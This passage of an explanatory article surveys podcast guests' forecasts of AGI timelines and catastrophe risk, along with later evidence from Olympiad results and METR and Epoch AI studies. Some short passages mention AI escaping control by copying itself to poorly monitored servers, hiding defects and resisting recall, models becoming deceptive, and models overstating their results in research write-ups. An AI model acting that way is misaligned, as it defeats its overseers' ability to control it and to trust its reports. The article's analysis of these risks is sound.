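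Miles gave the same range in 2025 as the limits of what a reasonable person could believe. Hoogland offered the range as his own uncertainty. It leaves open whether he thinks catastrophe is likely, but even its low end is above Grace's estimate. Hoogland described himself as "temperamentally optimistic, rationally doomy".

Hoogland was more definite about timing. He thought AI could be doing all AI research within three years, and gave five years as "maybe median", or about 2031. He allowed for a long tail of a decade or more. Part of his evidence came from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task can take a skilled human before AI's success rate falls to 50%. He expected AI to handle tasks that take a full working day within four years.

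Hoogland wanted more time but was unsure about a pause. He worried that a badly designed law could be worse than the problem, for example by locking humanity into permanent technological stagnation.

### Joscha Bach

Bach told Trazzi that AGI could come "any day now" or take 80 years, and that he leaned towards the next few years. He was open to the argument that existing systems already counted as AGI, saying that ChatGPT wrote better press releases, and sometimes better code, than some people he had worked with.

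He gave no probability of doom from AI. According to The Inside View's transcript, he considered a disaster that wiped out life on Earth and left nothing behind "extremely unlikely". He thought AGI might deliberately wipe out humanity but that this was "not super likely", which could mean anything from 1% to 30%.

Bach had once called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". He meant that people will eventually share the planet with smarter and more conscious minds, which will take over many of the decisions people make now, and he expected those minds to decide better. Many people who use the term p(doom) would count that loss of control as doom, so Bach could agree with a pessimist about what will happen and still give a much lower number.

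#### The case against delay

"Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Bach asked. He argued that slowing down research on cars would not have made them safe, only delayed them and made them worse. He thought the internet had gone well because lawmakers responded to actual harms as they appeared. He believed regulators would have blocked most of what makes it useful if it had needed approval in advance.

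He expected early AI rules to repeat this mistake. His example was European data protection law. Its most visible result is a cookie banner that people dismiss dozens of times a day, and hackers carry on as before. He wanted every new law to name a measurable benefit and to expire if it didn't deliver that benefit within a set period. By that standard, it was probably too early for many AI rules, because nobody yet knew how to measure their benefits.

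Bach also doubted that a delay could work. He thought somebody might reach AGI by combining a hundred copies of a freely available language model, each doing the job of one brain area. To rule that out, governments would have to roll technology back to before 2023, perhaps by banning powerful chips. Researchers might then turn to designs that need less computing power, which could be more dangerous because more people could run them.

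His position rested on a bleak view of life without AI. He compared humanity to a swarm of locusts, in which any group that consumes less loses out to the rest. He thought AI might help people foresee the consequences of their actions and act together. Delaying AI would therefore prolong a situation he already considered unsustainable.

Trazzi replied that a complete halt might be impossible, but that some slowing was still possible and good. This is a fair response to the point about enforcement, which shows only that delay is difficult. Bach also imagined an early microbe that wanted to postpone photosynthesis because it would displace so many existing organisms, although all complex life came from it. Trazzi answered that no microbe would press a button that had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Bach's analogy works only for someone who already thinks the odds are good, or who doesn't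 much mind being replaced.

Bach's own position also contains a tension. He told Trazzi that the most important safety research was on how AI could come to share purposes with people, and that it was "currently not happening". If AGI might arrive any day, a delay would give that research time to start. As a precaution, Bach preferred to begin small, with something like an artificial cat, under safety protocols similar to those in biotechnology.

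### Can people correct their mistakes in time?

Bach trusted people to fix problems as they appear, but Leahy thought that by the time a dangerous system failed a test it would be too late. Hoogland told Hsu that this disagreement exists across the whole field. Researchers who begin with an imagined superintelligence and reason backwards tend to think that humanity can "only be wrong once". Those who begin with current systems reply that companies have already made many mistakes and corrected them, one generation of models at a time.

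A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose ten more generations of AI are coming, each has a 20% chance of a flaw that could prove catastrophic, and people catch 95% of such flaws in time. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.20 × 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

If people catch only half of the flaws, the risk is 65%. If they catch 5%, it is 88%, close to Huebner's estimate. Two people could therefore agree about how often AI systems go wrong and still disagree about the risk, because they expect people to catch different shares of the flaws.

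The calculation treats each generation as a separate test of the same kind, and pessimists deny that later generations will fit this pattern. One version of their argument is the "sharp left turn", a scenario from Nate Soares. Krakovna and her colleagues found they each interpreted it differently, so she helped write a summary that split it into parts. In *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, she lists three claims: AI capabilities increase suddenly, existing alignment techniques then stop working, and people can't intervene effectively. Intervening could mean noticing the change and stopping the training run, agreeing on safety standards, or learning from earlier warning shots.

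The scenario needs all three claims to be true. A sudden jump would be survivable if alignment techniques carried over, or if people saw it coming and stopped. Krakovna also thought the original argument relied on an analogy with human evolution and didn't explain how such a jump would happen in a machine learning system. *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023) summarises a December 2022 debate on the same question. Leahy expected sudden jumps in capability to be a core difficulty, and Rohin Shah was less pessimistic.

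Hoogland studies a possible mechanism, sudden transitions in neural networks during training. Iron goes through a similar transition when it cools past a certain temperature. It suddenly becomes magnetic, and a tiny push at that moment can decide which way its north and south poles point. In *Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability*, he said he hoped to find such transitions in networks and catch dangerous abilities as they form, because later they might be "stuck and crystallized". Singular learning theory, the mathematics he uses, predicts these transitions, but researchers developed much of it for a different kind of learning from the one that trains today's models. He called it speculative that a small nudge could decide whether a model becomes deceptive.

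If he is right about transitions, both camps would have some support for their views. Sudden changes would leave less time to react, but researchers would also know where to look and when a small correction would have the most effect.

By 2026 Hoogland placed himself between the two camps. He thought people who study current systems underestimate the jumps that new algorithms could bring, and people who reason back from superintelligence underestimate how much researchers are learning about training. He also doubted that the models' good safety record would continue. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which gives them some grasp of what people want. Companies then train them further by rewarding success, and this stage is taking up a growing share of the effort. Hoogland feared that it was removing the human influence that had made earlier models fairly safe.

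Fixing problems as they appear has worked fairly well on systems that are weaker than people and easy to switch off. Bach acknowledged that AI could be the first technology where this approach fails, although he would find that somewhat surprising. Unlike a car, a sufficiently capable AI might hide its defects and resist a recall, so the history of cars and the internet is weak evidence about the systems that worry the pessimists most.

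## Guests who disagreed about when AGI would arrive

Trazzi's guests disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some thought scaling would lead to AGI, while others thought it would not be enough or that "AGI" had no clear meaning. Of the nine guests below, only Ethan Caballero and Shahar Avin are on record with both a date and a probability.

| Guest | Recorded | Definition of AGI | Timeline | Risk figure | Latest later view |
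|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Caballero | not stated; two episodes released in 2022 | highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks | 10% by about 2035; median 2040 | none found | 2023: same definition; no new date |
| Collin Burns | not stated; released early 2023 | none found | chapter title only: "plausibly" automating AI research within five years | none found | none found |
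| Shahar Avin | not stated; released 2022 | none found; the estimate is for "human-brain performance" | chapter title only: 50% by 2038 | none found | none found |
| David Krueger | not stated; released January 2023 | none found | chapter title only; no date found | none found | December 2023: AI safety is not purely technical; no date |
| Blake Richards | not stated; released 2022 | rejects the concept | none found | no number; not very concerned | 2023: co-wrote an essay calling AI's existential risk an illusion |
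| Raphaël Millière | not stated; released 2022 | none found | none found | no number; dismissed the risk | none found |
| Irina Rish | not stated; released 2022 | "augmented human intelligence" | chapter title only: truly general AI "within Irina's lifetime" | chapter title only; no number found | undated keynote on scaling; no new figure found |
| Breandan Considine | not stated; released 2023 | none found | chapter title only; no date found | no number; more optimistic than most | none found |
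| Aran Komatsuzaki | June 2022; released July 2023 | chapter title only | none found | none found | none found |

### Ethan Caballero's case for scaling

Caballero, then a master's student at Mila, was the show's keenest advocate of scaling, but his dates were surprisingly late. In the episode *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he gave a median of 2040 and a 10% chance of AGI by "probably like 2035". Trazzi asked for the year by which he was 90% confident AGI would arrive, but Caballero didn't give one.

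Huebner's median was 2028, but Caballero gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving in the period that includes that year. When Trazzi suggested that AI-designed chips might bring AGI within ten years, Caballero answered, "It may be 10 years, but not five years." He thus ruled out the five-year window that Leahy was planning for. Caballero's two figures also imply a 40% chance that AGI arrives between 2035 and 2040, which may be more precise than he intended, since he introduced the estimate with "I'll just say".

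His definition of AGI explains much of the delay. In the transcript, he credits it to NASA's website, but the wording is almost identical to OpenAI's charter. He agreed with Trazzi that an AI that could talk like a person but couldn't do robotics would not count. He expected AI to learn about the physical world from video, which he thought scaled much worse than text. YouTube had plenty of video, but he didn't think computers would be fast enough to make full use of it within five years.

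Text had the opposite problem. A scaling law predicts how a model's performance will improve with more computing power, more data or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Under OpenAI's original law, Caballero recalled, a billionfold increase in computing power called for a model a million times larger and a thousand times more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, from 2022, found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Training cost is roughly proportional to one multiplied by the other, so the same billionfold increase now called for about 32,000 times more of each:

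√1,000,000,000 ≈ 31,600.

That is about 32 times as much data as the older law required. Caballero concluded that text and code would run short sooner than people had thought. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told him that the best-placed organisation might be able to collect between 500 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

Caballero also thought Ajeya Cotra's report was wrong to count all the computation a buyer could afford. He pointed out that chips training one enormous model have to exchange data constantly, so the limit is the fastest single supercomputer. He expected whoever found the best way to pay for one to win the race.

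Trazzi thought Caballero was underrating code. He argued that if AI became very good at programming, engineers would become more productive and everything else would speed up. Caballero granted that this could lead to faster chips, so he allowed for ten years.

#### Predicting the bends

An ordinary scaling law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but many abilities improve slowly and then quickly, or the reverse. Caballero returned later in 2022 to discuss a formula for these bends, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, presented at a machine learning conference. With one bend, it is

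y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here *x* is the amount of computing power, data or parameters, *y* is the model's error, and *a* is the error that no amount of scaling removes. The bend comes at *d*, and *f* controls how gradual it is. The rest of the error falls along a line of slope −c₀ well before the bend and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. Each further bend adds another factor like the one in brackets.

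Trazzi said the episode was about using these laws to "superforecast AGI". That goal is too ambitious because the method needs enough training runs near a bend to predict what follows, and the prediction holds only until the next sharp bend. A forecaster whose runs all fall well short of a sudden jump in ability has no data for estimating *d*.

The outline of the second episode suggests that Caballero had changed his mind about the order of events. In one chapter, "Text AGI" produces new robot designs, but in the first interview he had agreed that text alone wouldn't be AGI. The outline gives no new median estimate. In his 2023 conference slides, he kept the old definition and argued that only the fastest path to AGI matters, because economic and military competition selects for it. Rish and Krueger co-wrote the paper with him, so three of the nine guests here had worked together on scaling.

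Komatsuzaki had won Caballero over to scaling in 2019, and expected software to improve before hardware, but no date for AGI has turned up.

### Burns, Avin and Krueger on timing

Burns was a second-year PhD student at Berkeley who studied how to find out what a language model "knows" from its internal activity. Trazzi's outline of the interview includes the chapters "IMO Gold Medal By 2026?", which refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad for top school students, and "Plausibly Automating AI Research In The Next Five Years". Counted from the episode's release, those five years end in early 2028. Neither title includes a probability, and "plausibly" could mean 10% or 60%.

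AI's progress in mathematics had already surprised Caballero. He had seen slides by the researcher Dan Hendrycks in which performance scaled worse in maths than in other subjects, but OpenAI then solved some old Olympiad problems earlier than the slides implied. He concluded only that maths would be easier than he had thought, not that it would be easy.

Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ran role-playing workshops in which players acted as governments and technology companies. One chapter of his 2022 episode is titled "50% Chance Of Human-brain Performance By 2038". It is unclear how he reached the figure. "Human-brain performance" might mean a machine that can do what a brain does, or only hardware that performs as many calculations per second, which could exist years before anybody knew how to make it think.

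Avin warned against treating published research as the frontier. In *Shahar Avin on How to Strategically Regulate Advanced AI*, he said companies weigh the publicity and talent that a paper attracts against the advantage of keeping a result private. Caballero had heard that DeepMind finished training two of its language models a year before publishing them. Forecasters who rely on papers may therefore be using information that is a year old.

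Avin saw uncertainty about timing as a reason to prepare early. He argued that once technology is changing the world week by week, regulators are too late unless they have powerful AI of their own, but that if they act long before then, they don't know what they are regulating. He wanted governments to pass rules soon and make them easy to update, whereas Bach preferred to wait for actual harms.

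Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, discussed timelines and a poker game against Caballero in the last chapter of his episode. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023) presents highlights from the conversation, but no date for AGI has turned up. Later that year, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) argued that safety is not a purely technical problem. Keeping a person in charge of an AI system's decisions gets more expensive as the system does more, and a company that pays for safety shares the benefit with everyone else. A company under competitive pressure may therefore neglect safety even when its engineers know what to do.

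### The case against AGI

Richards thought there was no such thing as AGI, so its arrival could not be dated. He began from the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning algorithm can outperform all others across every possible task. He acknowledged that most possible tasks are bizarre and useless. For the tasks people care about, he had only an intuition, not a proof, that AI could become good at a remarkably wide range of them but not all. The theorem does little to undermine Caballero's definition of AGI, since people can't learn everything either and the definition only requires AI to beat them at most valuable tasks.

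Richards's practical argument was stronger. Language models had become good at applying what they learned on one language task to another, but he had seen no convincing evidence that this would extend to any task people wanted. DeepMind had trained a single model, Gato, on games, conversation and robotics. Richards took Gato's results to show that training within one field still worked better than training across all of them.

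He therefore doubted that AI could improve itself in a runaway loop. An AI that writes excellent code might build a successor that writes better code but is no better at anything else, including manipulating people. One reader replied that the loop needs only ideas that increase output, since the added output funds more AI workers that produce more ideas. A coding system might also escape control without manipulating anyone, by copying itself to poorly monitored servers.

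Richards agreed that scale was necessary, but GPT-3 and DALL-E also depended on new designs, and he expected careful choices of data and architecture to keep mattering. He said he would reconsider if larger models, with no other changes, stopped doing silly things no matter how hard people probed them. He also thought AI lacked a way to connect an action with a result that arrives a month later, a problem known as long-term credit assignment.

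In 2023 Richards and three colleagues published "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" in the magazine *Noema*. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) cites the essay and includes the related argument that focusing on extinction can take attention away from other risks when budgets are limited.

Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, used "scaling maximalism" to mean the view that scale is all AI needs. Recent progress impressed him, but he doubted that deep learning could provide understanding, generalisation or compositionality, which is the ability to work out the meaning of a new combination from its parts. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog" and knows that it means something different. A model that has only learned which words tend to occur together might confuse the two. The conversation also covered the Wozniak test,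 which requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so a model could write a perfect recipe and still fail.

Considine discussed timelines and made predictions about the Turing test, but his chapter titles contain no dates.

#### Rish's augmented humans

Rish redefined AGI as augmented human intelligence. Under that definition, the aim is to extend what people can do, and machines need never overtake them. AI already augments people and could do so gradually for decades, so there is no clear threshold for forecasters to predict. Rish also discussed "truly general AI" within her lifetime, but that is too vague to test.

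Rish's episode has a chapter of nearly four minutes on her probability of existential risk from AGI, but no number has been found. She spent almost 19 minutes on why she didn't want to slow AI down. No new estimate has been found in her later talk, *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*.

### The gold medals

AI reached the Olympiad milestone in July 2025, well within the period Burns discussed. OpenAI tested an experimental language model under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and reached gold-medal level, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. Google DeepMind announced a gold for its Gemini model a few days later.

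DeepMind had won silver the year before by solving four of the six problems. The software developer Simon Willison thought the gold was much more impressive. In 2024, people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the specialised systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a single model worked from the original problems within the time limit.

The research group Epoch AI was less impressed. Both companies' models solved five problems and failed the sixth. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much From the IMO* rates the five as easy to medium and the sixth as "brutal", a level only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Because no problem fell between those levels, the contest couldn't show how far the models' ability extended. Epoch AI saw the result mainly as a gain in reliability.

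#### How much one result can prove

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What Will the IMO Tell Us About AI Math Capabilities?* gave AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's specialised systems, a 70% chance of gold, as a reader recalled in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. AlphaProof was not the system that took gold, so the forecast as worded scores 0.7² = 0.49. If the question had been whether any AI would win gold, a 70% forecast would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

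Even if a forecast is perfectly worded, one result is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right number. If the event happens, that outcome was only 1.4 times as likely under a 70% forecast as under a 50% one. If events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, it would take about 36 independent results, on average, to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1 over a rival who always says 50%. The two Olympiad golds aren't independent results, because both companies used similar methods on the same six problems.

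Avin's 50% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not human-brain performance arrives by 2038. Caballero took a bigger risk with his 10%. If AGI arrives by 2035, he will get a poor score of 0.81, and a rival forecast of 60% would have given that outcome six times the probability. His "not five years" can be tested in 2027. He will probably be right by his own definition of AGI, since AI would have to master a great deal of physical work within months.

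Rish's prediction about the "least impressive thing that won't happen in five years" should be easier to judge, because it would be wrong if the thing happened even once in that time. But the chapter title doesn't name the thing, and the five years run until 2027, so there is no result to report yet.

### Can AI do AI research?

Burns's other milestone is still unresolved. METR measured part of what it requires in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). In March 2025, models succeeded half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people about an hour. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take 27 hours, in a new, harder set with checkable answers, and this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled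 people it tested.

If that trend continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, just within Burns's five years. But a researcher also has to decide what is worth trying, often with no answer to check against.

Epoch AI tested that ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious fault in a researcher whose work nobody has time to check. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

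These findings are consistent if AI is much better at carrying out research than at originating it. Automating only the carrying out could still speed up the field considerably. But Burns's title says "automating AI research", and a model that recovers 15% of one human advance has not done that. The result comes from a single problem, so it doesn't show how models would do on others.

### What remains of the sceptics' objection

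Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad count against Richards's belief in specialisation. In 2024 DeepMind needed systems built for mathematics to win silver, but a year later language models took gold. OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's three-person team wanted a model that could also judge ambiguity and nuance outside mathematics. METR's results also weaken the argument from credit assignment. Models can now complete tasks of more than a day, although that is still well short of learning from a result that arrives after a month. Companies can also avoid part of the problem by rewarding good intermediate steps.

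Richards had a stronger case when he said that scale alone would not be enough. The models that won gold had learned to reason at length before answering, which took new training methods as well as more computing power. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 Interview* (2025). *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that scaling works only under certain conditions. For example, the data must be complex enough that a model never finishes learning from it, but regular enough to learn at all. Because developers kept changing their methods as they scaled, nobody has run the experiment that Richards said would change his mind.

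His objection to the concept of AGI also still holds, because none of these tests measured general ability. The Olympiad tested mathematics, METR tested mostly software, and Epoch AI set one research problem. The title of Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, *AI Math Capabilities Could Be Jagged for a Long Time*, suggests that progress may stay uneven even within mathematics. If AI overtakes people at different tasks in different years, any single date for AGI will be partly arbitrary.

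That justifies distrusting a median given without a definition of AGI, but not dismissing the danger. An AI that could do most AI research would speed up progress even if it couldn't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
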